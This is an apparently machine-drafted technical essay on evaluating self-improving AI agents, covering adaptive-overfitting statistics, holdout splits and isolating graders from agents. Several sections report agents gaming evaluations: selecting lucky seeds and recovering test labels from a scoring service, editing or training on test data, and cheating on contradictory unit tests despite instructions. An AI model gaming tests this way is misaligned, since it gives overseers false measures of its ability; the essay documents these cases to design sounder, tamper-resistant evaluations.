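If a version is fixed before the test, the probability that its measured pass rate is wrong by more than τ is at most 2e^(−2nτ²), where n is the number of tasks. For k versions, all fixed in advance, the probability that any of them is that far off is at most k times that bound. Because the bound falls exponentially as n grows, the number of tasks needed grows only with log k. With 20 fixed versions and 200 tasks, the probability that no score is off by more than about 13 percentage points is at least 95%.

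If the loop reads each score before it writes the next version, the test helps determine what it writes. The guarantee then has to cover every version the loop might produce. A score on 200 tasks can take 201 values, so the second version could be any of 201, the third any of 201², and the twentieth any of 201¹⁹. The logarithm of 201¹⁹ is 19 times the logarithm of 201, so the required test size now grows in proportion to the number of submissions. For 20 submissions on 200 tasks, the same calculation guarantees only that scores are within about 51 points of the truth, which is too wide a margin to be useful.

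Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) show in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that if earlier results contain b bits of information, the next result can be up to 2^b times as likely to mislead as it would be on fresh data.

The same group had founded this line of research, called adaptive data analysis, a year earlier in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014). They asked how large a dataset must be to answer k questions accurately when each question may depend on earlier answers. The table gives the main terms and omits smaller factors.

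| How submissions arise and what comes back | Test size needed for k submissions | Going from 100 submissions to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All fixed in advance, exact scores | grows with log k | 1.5 times as many tasks |
| Each may depend on earlier scores, exact scores | grows with k | 10 times as many |
| Each may depend on earlier scores, scores with added noise | grows roughly with √k | about 3 times as many |

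Adding noise helps because an exact average reveals more about the test's particular tasks than is needed to judge how good the agent is. More elaborate methods can in principle answer far more questions than noise alone, but they take too long to compute. *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* (Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) reports that practical methods that use randomness can answer about n² adaptive questions from n samples, while any method without randomness can fail after roughly n questions if the questioner has unlimited computing power. An evaluator that returns exact pass rates uses no randomness. These results describe growth rates, so they don't imply that a 200-task test can support 40,000 submissions.

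A simulation in the 2015 paper shows how large the effect can be. Dwork and colleagues generated a training set and a holdout set, each with 10,000 examples and 10,000 variables. They assigned the labels at random, so no classifier could be expected to beat 50% on new data. The analyst kept only variables whose correlation with the label was large enough and had the same sign in both sets, then built a classifier in which the 500 strongest voted. This classifier scored over 63% on the holdout set.

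The analyst had checked each of the 500 variables separately against the holdout set. Each had a tiny chance correlation with the holdout labels, and the vote added these correlations together. Choosing the luckiest of many classifiers cannot explain a result like this. With 10,000 examples the standard error is half a percentage point, so even the best of 10,000 independent classifiers would show only about 52% accuracy.

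### Why heavily reused benchmarks often hold up

The simulation is close to a worst case, and ordinary research has shown much less overfitting. When researchers built new test sets for the image benchmarks ImageNet and CIFAR-10, absolute scores dropped, but models that did better on the old tests generally did better on the new ones too. An analysis of more than a hundred competitions on the machine-learning platform Kaggle, cited by Allouah and Duchi, found little severe overfitting from ordinary use of the leaderboards, although Dwork and colleagues had pointed to Kaggle competitions in 2014 as clear evidence of overfitting.

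Similarity between models is one explanation, and Mania and colleagues proved that similarity also tightens the guarantees when submissions depend on earlier scores. Another is that people mostly react to clear new records and ignore other scores, which is the idea behind the Ladder leaderboard design. The results with several criteria suggest that this habit gives less protection when developers watch many scores at once.

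*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about AI agents. In its experiments, Claude agents developed machine-learning models for eight datasets, in runs of up to several hundred attempts. The agents saw only their scores on a validation set. On all eight datasets, those scores stayed close to the scores on a holdout set that the agents never saw. Telling the agents only whether they had improved worked about as well as giving them the full score.

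Bertran and colleagues think the reason is that good strategies are short. They had another agent summarise a strategy in 32 tokens, then gave the summary to a fresh agent that had the training data but not the validation set. The fresh agent matched the original agent's score to within 5% at 38 of the 41 points where the original had reached a new best. A summary that short can hold little information about the quirks of a particular validation set.

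These results depend on two conditions that many agent tests do not meet. First, the validation sets had at least 5,000 examples. At that size, the best of 300 versions that all have a true accuracy of 50% gains only about 2 points from luck, even if their errors are independent. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, and the company in the example has 50. Second, the agents were not pushed to exploit the validation set. They were told to try a range of approaches and choose between them using the metric. In a separate experiment, Bertran and colleagues let agents read the validation examples and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result.

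### Nine agents and a scoring service

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, describe agents that had access to scores but not labels and did exploit the test. The agents were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, and their research problem was weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model with labels from a weaker one. The problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The measure of success was the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

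PGR = (s − w) / (c − w)

Here w is the accuracy of the weak teacher, s is the accuracy of the strong model after the weak teacher has trained it, and c is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. A PGR of 0 means that the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 means that it did as well as it does when trained on correct labels. Dividing by the gap, c − w, also magnifies the effect of luck. If the gap is 20 points, one point of accuracy gained by luck adds 0.05 to the PGR.

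The weak model had half a billion parameters and the strong one had 4 billion. In the main task, the models judged which of two chat responses was better. Wen and colleagues removed all training and test labels from the sandboxes where the agents worked. The agents could send their predictions to a remote service as often as they liked, and it returned the PGR. The agents also shared findings on a forum and could copy each other's code.

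Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, or 800 agent-hours, for about $18,000.

Part of the agents' work was choosing lucky random seeds. A seed is a number that fixes the chance elements of a training run, such as the order of the examples, so the same method produces slightly different models with different seeds. In the most extreme case, an agent trained models with many seeds, kept the highest-scoring one, used it to train the next generation, and repeated the process. Some of those models may really have been a little better, but the score still came from the best of many seeds and didn't show what the method normally achieves. Wen and colleagues concede that with unlimited submissions, "essentially our test set is a validation set". Agents also recovered some test labels from the scores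 the service returned.

Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions suppressed this behaviour only when the cap was very tight, at about 10 submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Under any cap loose enough to be practical, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully but still did the same things. Even ten submissions leave some room for luck. If ten versions each have a true success rate of 50%, the best score among them on 200 tasks will be about 55%.

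Testing on data that differed from the training data was not enough either. The chat test included examples from collections outside the training data, but the agents received scores on those too. On the mathematics and coding datasets, agents found shortcuts such as picking the most common answer to a problem. These shortcuts also worked on the test questions chosen to differ from the training data, which came from a different source in mathematics and were harder problems from the same collection in coding. Wen and colleagues had kept these two datasets out of the main run partly for this reason.

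They then used both datasets to check how much of the improvement was real. Anthropic's summary, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), reports that the agents' best method from the chat task reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still twice the human baseline. The second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on coding. Lucky seeds on the chat test could not have produced the 0.94, so the best method contained a real advance. The rules allowed tuning of settings on the new datasets, though not changes to the method, so selection may have affected these scores too. Anthropic disqualified entries in which it caught agents gaming the task, but did not estimate how much the choice of seeds had added to the 0.97.

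The researchers also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training systems. Accuracy on a held-out evaluation rose by half a point, which was within the noise. The technical report identifies this method as one that had scored 0.78 on the chat task, although Anthropic's summary calls it the most effective. Wen and colleagues suspect that they drew out the larger model's own judgements badly, since they tried only one simple way of asking for them. A single trial of one idea is also not conclusive. They observe that the agents' ideas tend to rely on features of the particular models and datasets the agents used to develop them.

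## Choosing the test tasks and the moment of testing

In the weak-to-strong experiment, the score on the chat task the agents had worked on supports a different claim from the later scores on mathematics and coding, so it helps to write down the claim before choosing test tasks. People who report that an agent improved usually mean one of four things.

| Claim | Tasks to test on | When to test |
|---|---|---|
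| The agent got better at these tasks | The training tasks again | After evolution |
| It got better at new tasks of the same kind | Unseen tasks from the same source | After evolution, with the agent frozen |
| It got better at a new kind of task | Unseen tasks that differ in a way stated beforehand | After evolution, with the agent frozen |
| It learns as it goes | A stream of new tasks | During evolution, with each task scored before its feedback arrives |

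Getting better at the same tasks is useful if the agent will repeat them, as with a monthly business report. In *SEA-Eval*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2026) had agents repeat one task and counted the tokens they used. One agent framework, GenericAgent, cut its token use by about 68% over the repetitions, while another, OpenClaw, barely cut it. Jiang and colleagues treat such a drop as a sign of genuine evolution. But an agent that had merely saved its first solution would also use fewer tokens, so the drop shows that memory worked on that task but is weak evidence of improvement on other tasks.

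Success on one of these tests does not imply success on another. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compares AI research agents with and without earlier experience. With experience from the same task, every model improved on more tasks than it got worse on. With experience from other tasks, five models still did, but Gemini and LongCat got worse on more tasks than they improved on.

A claim about a new kind of task has to specify what is new. *EmbodiedCLBench* (2026) tests whether experience carries over to harder tasks. Its agents, which act on images of their surroundings, learn from basic tasks and then attempt advanced ones they have not seen. For the bug-fixing company, a new kind of task might instead mean another codebase or programming language, and each would need its own test.

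### Testing after the agent has evolved

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, sort evaluations by whether the system improves before the test, during it, or both. In an offline evaluation, all the improvement comes first:

1. Split the tasks and record which ones belong to the held-out test.
2. Evolve the agent on the training tasks, using the validation set to choose between versions.
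3. Freeze the chosen version.
4. Run both the frozen version and the starting version on the held-out test, with a fresh copy of the agent for every task.
5. Report both scores, and release no test scores, traces or logs to the loop.

The starting version of the agent has to take the same test because the held-out tasks may be easier or harder than the training tasks. Comparing a training score from before evolution with a test score from after it would mix that difference in difficulty with the agent's improvement.

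*Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) follows this schedule with a random half of the tasks held out. Only scores and traces from the other half can influence the proposed changes, the choice of version, the updates and the decision to stop. The decision to stop is easy to overlook, but an engineer who ends the run when the held-out score peaks has used the test to help choose the version. The study measures held-out scores after each round, but the agents that rewrite the harness never receive them.

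### Testing while the agent learns

An online evaluation mixes testing and learning, and the order within each task keeps them apart:

1. Give the agent a task it has not seen.
2. Score the attempt and record the score permanently.
3. Release the feedback and let the agent update itself.
4. Go on to the next task.

Each task serves as a held-out test of size one. When the agent attempts the fifth task, its state depends only on the first four, and the fifth is not used as a test again once its feedback has been given. The agent must not be able to read ahead, so *AgentStream* (2026) reveals each task only after the agent has finished the previous one.

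Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues used this schedule in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026). Statisticians call it test-then-train or prequential evaluation. The researchers arranged 109 tasks from four environments into streams and ran each stream in five different orders. The agent, built on a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, made 16 parallel attempts at each task from the same state. The evaluator scored those attempts before any of that experience entered the agent's context or weights.

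The agent passed 28.8% of attempts on average when it carried nothing over. Keeping successful past attempts in its context raised this to 49.4%, and also training its weights raised it to 51.6%. The gain from context is convincing, since the agent beat the version without memory in all 20 streams. The further 2.2 points are less convincing, because training the weights helped in only 13 or 14 of the 20 streams. Also, 49.4% and 51.6% are the best results from their groups of methods, so luck may have contributed to both.

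The right comparison depends on what the agent starts with. If the company's agent begins the stream with last year's instruction file, comparing it with an agent that has no memory would count last year's lessons as this year's learning. In *GenMem* (2026), two copies of the agent start with the same memory, but one cannot write to it, so any difference in results must come from what the other learned during the stream.

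An online score is an average over an agent that keeps changing, so it doesn't show how good the final version is. *EvoDisco* (2026) measures the final version by combining both schedules. The agent goes through a stream once, writing to memory as it works, and then takes a held-out test in which it can read its memory but not change it. A stream also rarely returns to earlier kinds of task, so an online score can miss forgetting. To detect it, *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) tests frozen copies of the agent from several points in the stream on separate held-out sets for each task family.

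### Why only the first attempt counts

Suppose the company gives two agents the same six new bugs in the same order. After the first attempt at each bug, the evaluator releases the unit-test log, which includes the expected values, and the agent tries again. Agent A only copies the expected values into its memory. Agent B works out a rule from the logs for bugs 1 and 3 that also applies to bugs 4 and 6. Without memory, either agent would pass only bugs 2 and 5.

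| | Bug 1 | Bug 2 | Bug 3 | Bug 4 | Bug 5 | Bug 6 | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A, first attempt | fail | pass | fail | fail | pass | fail | 2 |
| Agent A, second attempt | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | 6 |
| Agent B, first attempt | fail | pass | fail | pass | pass | pass | 4 |
| Agent B, second attempt | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | 6 |

On second attempts the agents tie at six out of six, although agent A has learned nothing that would help with a seventh bug. Averaging the two attempts would still overstate what agent A learned, because it would get 8 out of 12, or 67%, twice its score without memory. Only the first attempts show that agent B learned something it could use on new bugs.

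Mirtaheri and colleagues' protocol lets the agent keep practising on a task after the evaluator has scored it. These further rounds give the agent experience but do not count toward the main score.

The rule also applies to pieces smaller than a task. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* describes a contest to build very small language models that predict held-out text well. One entry kept training during the test, but it learned from each chunk of a document only after that chunk was scored, and it reset at the end of each document. OpenAI accepted the entry as valid but notes that such approaches needed careful review.

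### Splitting the tasks

The split between training and test tasks should be final before the agent's first update. Anyone who splits the tasks later may unintentionally put more of the tasks the agent handles well into the test set. The self-improvement loop may also have processed some of the test tasks by then.

A random split of individual tasks can still put near-copies in both the training and test sets. If three of the company's 120 bugs come from the same rounding rule, an agent that trains on one of them has effectively seen the answer to the other two. The company should link any tasks that share an answer, a template or a source, and assign each linked group as a whole to the training, validation or test set, much as EvoSkill v2 groups related tasks.

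Finding the links takes more than a search for identical text. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares the descriptions of 1,535 training tasks with those of 3,251 benchmark tasks by exact wording, near-duplicate search and meaning, but it leaves out the reference answers. Two bug reports can look unrelated and still have the same fix, so the company should compare the fixes as well.

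*Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026) shows that when test questions share a few templates, a few leaked phrases can affect all of them. The study tested an agent that answers business questions from a database. The test included 16 ambiguous questions built from only two families of templates. Before the final run, a check of the agent's handwritten synonym list found five phrases that matched all 16 ambiguous questions but appeared nowhere in the development or validation questions, so whoever added them must have taken them from the test. The phrases were then deleted, but the paper still describes the test as one with prior exposure. Using only two template families also made the test narrow, because none of the 16 questions triggered the agent's main method for handling ambiguity.

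When tasks build on one another, it also matters whether the test tasks could have influenced the training tasks. Jin and colleagues give the example of two AI Mathematical Olympiad competitions, where one of the gold-medal solutions in the second reuses code from the winner of the first. Excluding the first competition by name from the training sources would still let in the second, along with the reused code. They therefore held out 12 competitions and drew lessons only from 148 others that the held-out ones could not have influenced.

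A split can also make the training and test tasks too different. If the training tasks contain nothing relevant to the test, a flat score is little evidence of whether the agent can learn. *EvoAgentBench* excludes tasks without a shared ability, so every test task requires at least one ability that the training tasks also require. Its results can support a claim about related tasks, but they don't show how the agent would do on whatever work comes in next.

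*EvoAgentBench* also prefers test tasks on which the starting agent scored low or in the middle, since those leave more room for improvement. Anyone who copies this rule should run the starting agent again after choosing the tasks, because some of the low scores will have been bad luck. The agent will on average score higher on those tasks next time, even if it hasn't changed.

### Tasks written after the last update

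Tasks that did not exist when the agent last changed are attractive because the evolving state cannot contain copies of them. The company could freeze its agent on 1 June and test it on the bugs that customers report in June and July. A later date still leaves several problems:

- The content may be old. A bug reported in July may have the same cause as one fixed in March.
- The answer may be public by the time the test runs, and an agent with web access can look it up.
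- The new tasks may be easier or harder than the old ones, so the starting version has to attempt them too.
- If the people who write the tasks have studied the agent's failures, they may write tasks that suit it or that it is bound to fail.

The date also protects the test only until the evolver reads the June and July traces.

### GDPevo: known rules in new combinations

Test designers can create tasks that are linked from the start instead of looking for links between existing ones. *GDPevo* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for business work such as sales, finance, healthcare administration and law. Its 240 tasks are divided into 24 groups of ten. The tasks in each group share one simulated business, with five used for training and five held out.

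AI agents built the tasks by breaking each workflow into small rules that a model could not know in advance because they are one company's internal conventions. In the group on sales leads, one rule gives priority to sponsors and another excludes blacklisted contacts. Each training task uses only some of the group's rules, and the test tasks combine them in new ways. A test task might need both the sponsor and blacklist rules even though no training task used them together. An agent that learned both rules can solve that task, but not by copying a training answer.

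An agent works through the training tasks and writes what it learned into a skill file. For the test, a new agent loads the file in a separate container that holds only permitted files. Each test process solves only one task, so notes from one test task cannot help with the next. Zhou and colleagues ran every test task three times and scored the results with fixed code instead of an LLM judge.

The table shows average test scores, in percent, for four amounts of help during training.

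| Model | No training | Questions only | Scores on own attempts | Questions and answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.6 | 55.1 | 59.3 | 67.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.4 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 64.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 46.1 | 51.0 | 55.5 | 60.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Preview | 43.6 | 46.2 | 47.2 | 48.8 |

Training improved every model's score, by between 2.6 and 16.4 points. Opus 4.8 with access to the answers had the largest gain and improved in 23 of the 24 groups. Seeing only the questions also helped, so part of the improvement may come from knowing how to use the databases rather than from learning the rules. All the scores are well below the 91.6% that people working with GPT-5.5 reached with the full training material, including answers, notes and grading code.

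The size of the gains depends partly on how the tasks were chosen. Zhou and colleagues kept a group of tasks only if a trial agent scored roughly 40–60% without training, gained about 10–30 points from training with answers, and still finished below 80%. The trial agent ran on GPT-5.5, whose final results fall well within those ranges. The benchmark is therefore better for comparing agents than for predicting how much an agent would gain in an ordinary business.

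In one group of tasks, on court administration, training made the agent worse at the held-out tasks. With a skill file written from the training answers, DeepSeek's model scored 73.9% when it repeated the training tasks but 39.8% on the held-out ones, down from 48.4% without training. The skill file presented facts about particular training tasks as general rules. For example, several training answers left out certain fees, so the file included a rule never to charge them.

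Zhou and colleagues also tried skill files on groups from other business areas. Files written from training answers lowered the score in five of six pairings, by up to 5 points. Files written from the agent's own scored attempts raised it in three of the six and never lowered it by more than 1 point. Each pairing had only five test tasks, so differences of this size could easily be chance.

### How many test tasks are enough

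If an agent's true pass rate is p, the standard error of its measured pass rate on n independent tasks is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The table assumes that p is 50%, where the error is largest. Both versions should attempt the same tasks when measuring a gain, because tasks that both pass or both fail then cancel out. If a share d of the tasks changes result between versions, the standard error of the gain is roughly √(d / n). The last column assumes that d is 20%.

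| Test tasks | Value of one task | Standard error of a pass rate | 95% range | Standard error of a gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 points | 11.2 points | ±22 points | 10.0 points |
| 100 | 1 point | 5.0 points | ±10 points | 4.5 points |
| 500 | 0.2 points | 2.2 points | ±4 points | 2.0 points |

A gain should be about twice its standard error before anyone relies on it. On the same assumption, a measured gain of 10 points meets this standard with about 80 tasks, and a gain of 5 points with about 320. The smallest gain that meets it is about 13 points on the company's 50 held-out bugs and about 15 points on a 34-task test on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work.

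Running a test task again adds less information than running a new, unrelated one. *ImproveAnyTask* (2026) reports a score from 250 responses to 25 questions from AIME, a mathematics competition. At a 50% pass rate, the standard error would be 3.2 points with 250 independent questions and 10 points with 25 questions answered once each. The actual standard error lies between the two, and it is close to 10 if the model nearly always passes or nearly always fails a given question. The same applies to related tasks, so 16 questions from two templates provide much less information than 16 unrelated ones.

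*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes loops that rewrite an agent's prompts, mostly for reviewing contracts, with fixed checks that can overrule an LLM judge. The paper's one claim of generalization rests on a test near the small end of the table. The largest of its ten test suites had 100 cases, 81 for training and 19 held out. After optimization, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the training cases and 10.5 points on the held-out cases. Wahi considers such similar gains "unlikely to be coincidence."

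The gains are nine cases out of 81 and two held-out cases out of 19. The held-out score can only move in steps of 5.3 points, and 10.5 is the step closest to 11.1, so the close match means very little. If only two held-out cases changed result, and each was equally likely to improve or worsen, both would improve one time in four. If other cases also changed and cancelled out, a net gain of two would be even more likely by chance. The standard error of the held-out gain is at least 7 points, so the result is compatible with no improvement and with one of more than 20 points.

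The held-out result is therefore weak evidence of generalization. It makes a large loss on new cases unlikely, and Wahi reports that rerunning an unchanged suite usually shifted the result by at most one case. But each pass rate comes from a single run, and Wahi warns in the limitations section against treating any of the paper's results as statistically significant.

The other suites that had a holdout put four to eight cases in it, so each case was worth 12.5 to 25 points. Wahi calls such a score a smoke alarm, not a measurement, which seems right. It can show that a new prompt has broken the agent, but a rise of one case is almost no evidence of improvement.

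Most suites had fewer than 20 cases. For these, Wahi skipped the holdout and relied on the fixed checks and an LLM reviewer to catch overfitting. This is defensible, because holding out four of 19 cases would weaken the training and reveal little. But neither check measures performance on new cases, so the scores on those suites support only the claim that the agent got better at those tasks.

A team with so few tasks can also write more, or use the online schedule, which scores the agent's first attempt at each of the 19 cases before the agent learns from it. Another option is to divide the cases into several parts and repeat the whole evolution from the start, holding out a different part each time. This tests the method on every case, but it requires several runs and produces several agents, none of which has been tested on all 19.

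## Building the separation between the agent and its test

The company has chosen its 50 held-out bugs and decided to test the agent after it has evolved. It now has to build a set-up in which the loop cannot reach those bugs. The barrier has to be in place before the first update, because it cannot protect anything the loop has already read. Building the set-up takes eight steps.

### 1. Write down who may read each item

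*EvoAgentBench* includes a table of who can access what, which is a good example to follow. It has a row for each kind of material, such as training traces, test prompts and test answers, and a column for each party. The curators who built the benchmark can read everything, and only they can read the test answers and test traces. The automatic methods under comparison get the prompts, traces and results of the training tasks, but receive a test prompt only when the test runs.

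The table also shows an exception, Anchor Skill, a reference method that the curators built. For each test task, it receives a label that determines which skills it loads, and the curators derived these labels from material that included the test answers. Anchor Skill raised average scores by 5.8 to 10.5 points, depending on the model, while the automatic methods changed them by −2.4 to +5.7 points. Without the row for labels, a reader could easily conclude that Anchor Skill was the best method. *EvoAgentBench* describes it as a diagnostic reference that nobody could deploy.

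The company also needs rows for test scores and grader code, which the *EvoAgentBench* table does not have. Until the company retires the test, its own table might look like this:

| Held-out material | Solver | Evolver | Evaluator | Engineers who run the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug reports (prompts) | During the test | Never | Yes | Never |
| Fixes and unit tests (answers) | Never | Never | Yes | Never |
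| Traces | Its own, during the attempt | Never | Yes | After the final score |
| Scores | Never | Never | Yes | After the choice of version is final |
| Grader code | Never | Never | Yes | Before the run, to check it |

Without such a table, who can read what depends on default settings. For example, the unit-test log contains the expected values, and the testing software saves it in a default location.

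### 2. Fix the split and the grader

An evolver that can change the split can raise its score by dropping the tasks it fails, so the software should store the split where the evolver cannot edit it. In the loops Wahi describes, the starting agent attempts every case once. The software then divides the cases so that both parts have the same share of passes and failures, and keeps that division for the whole run. Balancing the two parts this way helps with small tests, where a random split can put most of the easy cases on one side.

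The grader needs the same protection. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) points out that if a loop can revise its own evaluation criteria, higher scores may only reflect a change in what it measures. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes agents that wrote their own tests while they improved. Weaker agents often spoiled strategies that had been working but kept the easy tests they had written. Stronger agents were more stable but could still misjudge their performance when the real tasks differed from the ones they had practised on. The study concludes that the signal for accepting changes has to come from outside, and that the agent must not be able to write, observe or directly optimise it.

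The company should check the grader before freezing it. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) ran three agents on 41 families of engineering tasks and treated any task that all three failed as possibly defective. This exposed a bug in the evaluator that the benchmark's own consistency checks had missed. The company could do the same with a few unrelated agents before the self-evolution loop starts, and should repeat the check whenever it changes the grader or its environment.

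### 3. Put the evaluator and the test data out of reach

The held-out bugs, their fixes and the evaluator belong on a machine the loop has no credentials for. In *MELD* (2026), a system of research agents, the evaluators run outside the agents' workspace and restore the protected scoring files before each validation, so tampering with those files cannot affect the next score.

A list of files the agent may read is safer than a list of files it may not, because forgetting a file on the first list breaks the run, which somebody notices, while forgetting one on the second leaks the test without anyone noticing. Zhou and colleagues used a list of permitted files for GDPevo's containers (isolated environments for running software).

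*AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can build agents, also separates the model from the evaluation data in time. While the model works, its environment holds only data that no evaluation case uses. The environment with the full data starts after the model's container has stopped. Trashchenkov instead stores no held-out cases and generates them on demand from a private random seed, so only the seed has to stay secret. This works for engineering problems whose numbers can be varied, but not for a fixed collection of old bugs.

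Trashchenkov rejects the much easier option of leaving the files where they are and telling the agent not to look, because nothing forces the agent to obey. In *PostTrainBench*, as described earlier, some agents labelled questions as test questions in their own code and trained on them anyway.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how instructions and access to the tests affect cheating. They altered unit tests to contradict the task description, so an agent could pass only by cheating, and told the agents not to modify the tests. GPT-5 cheated on 66% of one set of SWE-bench tasks under a loosely worded instruction and on 54% under a strict one. Hiding the tests brought successful cheating close to zero.

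Instructions sometimes work very well. On simpler tasks, the strictest one cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%, but it left o3, another OpenAI model, at 33%. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. Anyone relying on an instruction would have to retest it for every model and type of task, and in a self-evolving agent the instruction may also have to survive many rounds of changes to the prompts. Removing access to the test does not depend on the agent's behaviour, provided the barrier holds.

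Hiding the tests also lowered the agents' scores on the original, solvable tasks. That is a drawback in ordinary coding, where developers run tests to check their work, but it is not a reason to reveal a held-out test, which the solver should never see.

An agent's good behaviour so far does not justify leaving its access open. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) identifies 24 tasks in the AutoLab benchmark where an agent could earn points through a shortcut. Several agents solved such tasks properly, but another agent may still take the shortcut. Nineteen of the 24 problems came from weaknesses in the evaluation software or from material that was meant to be hidden but that the agent could reach, so the study lists isolation among the first repairs.

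Some tests need to give agents internet access. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) does this while asking agents to rank experiments by their likely results. Under a written policy, an agent must stop and record the step if a permitted search turns up a prohibited result, and the researchers check the complete record afterwards. The benchmark also has 16 private tasks with unpublished results, which agents cannot look up. Twelve of the 13 configurations still beat random rankings on those tasks, which is better evidence of ability than a search record that shows no prohibited results.

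### 4. Copy the frozen state into a fresh environment

To test the chosen version, the company copies only its weights, skills, memory, prompts and code into a new container. If the company tests it on the machine that runs the loop, the solver may find old session histories and caches there, and will leave new ones that the evolver can read.

*SkillBuffBench* (2026) keeps runs separate by giving each one a new temporary workspace and a new session. Runs do not share history, caches or memory, and the researchers collect the outputs, logs and measurements without feeding anything into a later run. Runs may reuse the login details for the model, but not project notes that the harness loads automatically. These rules are for runs that start with empty memory. A self-evolving agent's memory is part of what the company wants to test, so its container should start with a copy of that memory.

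Programs can keep running after the task that started them ends. In *RecreationWorld* (2026), where agents rebuild existing software, the evaluation ends all of the agent's processes and freezes its files when the agent submits its work. Before each run, the researchers also test the barriers from the restricted account the agent will use. If an isolation check fails, they invalidate the run instead of lowering its score. This is right because nobody knows what the score would have been with the barrier in place.

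A check that never raises an alarm may be broken. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026) sets up four barriers to keep the process that writes an agent's memory from seeing future tasks. One is a function that accepts only a past episode as input. For each barrier, the researchers plant the defect it should catch and require the check to detect it. The company could place a dummy file beside the held-out bugs, log in with the evolver's account and confirm that it cannot open the file. It should then open access on purpose, with only the dummy file there, and confirm that the alarm goes off.

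### 5. Disable memory writes and reflection

Freezing the agent means finding everything that can write to its state, including processes that run after a task has ended. The agent in *Learning on the Job* (2026) has tools to search its memory, create notes, enrich them and give feedback on them. It writes only after each task, in a reflection turn where it reads the feedback and records a rule, so it would still learn if writes were blocked only while the solver works. To test such an agent, the company would keep the search tool and switch off the other three tools and the reflection turn.

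If this agent tries to save a note during a task, the system acknowledges the request but does not save the note. This is meant to keep confident mistakes out of memory, but it would also suit a held-out test. An error message might change how the solver works, whereas an acknowledgement lets it carry on as usual.

If writes stay on, the agent that attempts the fiftieth bug is no longer the one the company froze. The company can detect this by computing a checksum, a short code derived from a file's contents, for the evolving state before and after the test. If the two checksums differ, something has written to the state. A version number updated by hand is less reliable because people forget to change it.

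### 6. Run the test

The evaluator gives the starting version and the frozen version the same limits, and it needs a rule for when to retry failed attempts. Trashchenkov's evaluator retries an attempt only if the infrastructure failed, such as when a connection dropped, and reports results with and without those retries. A wrong or malformed answer counts as a failure. If the solver has a 50% chance of fixing each bug and the evaluator retries every failure once, the pass rate rises from 50% to 75% with no improvement in the agent.

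Grading can itself leak answers because the evaluator usually has to run the agent's code. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that KernelBench, a benchmark of programs for graphics processors, left correct answers in memory that submitted code could read.

*Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) presents SplitBench, a framework that separates running the agent's code from judging it. SplitBench copies the agent's finished work into a fresh environment for each test, or for each group of tests that the benchmark runs together. A trusted program keeps the expected answers outside that environment. It sends in the test inputs, receives the outputs and compares them with the answers itself.

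SplitBench converted 180 of 202 tasks from two coding benchmarks to this design, and its verdicts agreed with those of the original graders on 98.7% of attempts. Agents then attacked the converted tasks with access to the grading code but not the expected answers, and SplitBench rejected 75% of their attempts. Most of the others succeeded because the original tests were too weak to tell a wrong solution from a right one. Hiding the expected answers is therefore worthwhile for the company, but it does not make up for weak unit tests.

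### 7. Store the results outside the loop

The evaluator should write scores, traces and logs to storage that the loop cannot read. Otherwise, a loop that collects traces automatically will collect the evaluator's too, and the earlier steps will only have delayed the leak.

Trashchenkov publishes only aggregate results, because an agent's solution to a held-out case, or the evaluator's output on it, can reveal the answer. After each round, Wahi's loops receive only the overall pass rate on the held-out cases and use it to watch for overfitting. This hides the details of failures, but the pass rate still carries some information about the held-out cases, so it is safer to send nothing until the final version has been chosen.

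### 8. Delete the test copy

Once the results are in storage, the company deletes the container, the copied agent and anything it wrote. The original frozen version stays where it was.

If the company skips this step, it has two almost identical agents, one with a session history full of held-out bugs. An engineer who restarts the loop from that copy will feed the test into the next round of evolution. Caches and automatic backups need the same treatment because they can bring back a deleted file.

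### EvoSkill v2

EvoSkill v2 builds much of this separation into the software that runs its loop. Huang and colleagues divide the work among three agents: a benchmark adaptor, a solver and an evolver.

The adaptor runs once, before the evolver writes any skills. The user gives it a description of the benchmark, the data, a grader and usually a split. It produces a reference folder for the evolver and a short program that lists every task and the set it belongs to. Huang and colleagues keep the adaptor and evolver separate because an agent that did both jobs could raise a low score by changing which tasks count.

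The adaptor's instructions are to keep the grader and anything about validation or held-out tasks out of the reference folder. This part of the separation depends on an agent following an instruction, so the researchers checked the folder by hand.

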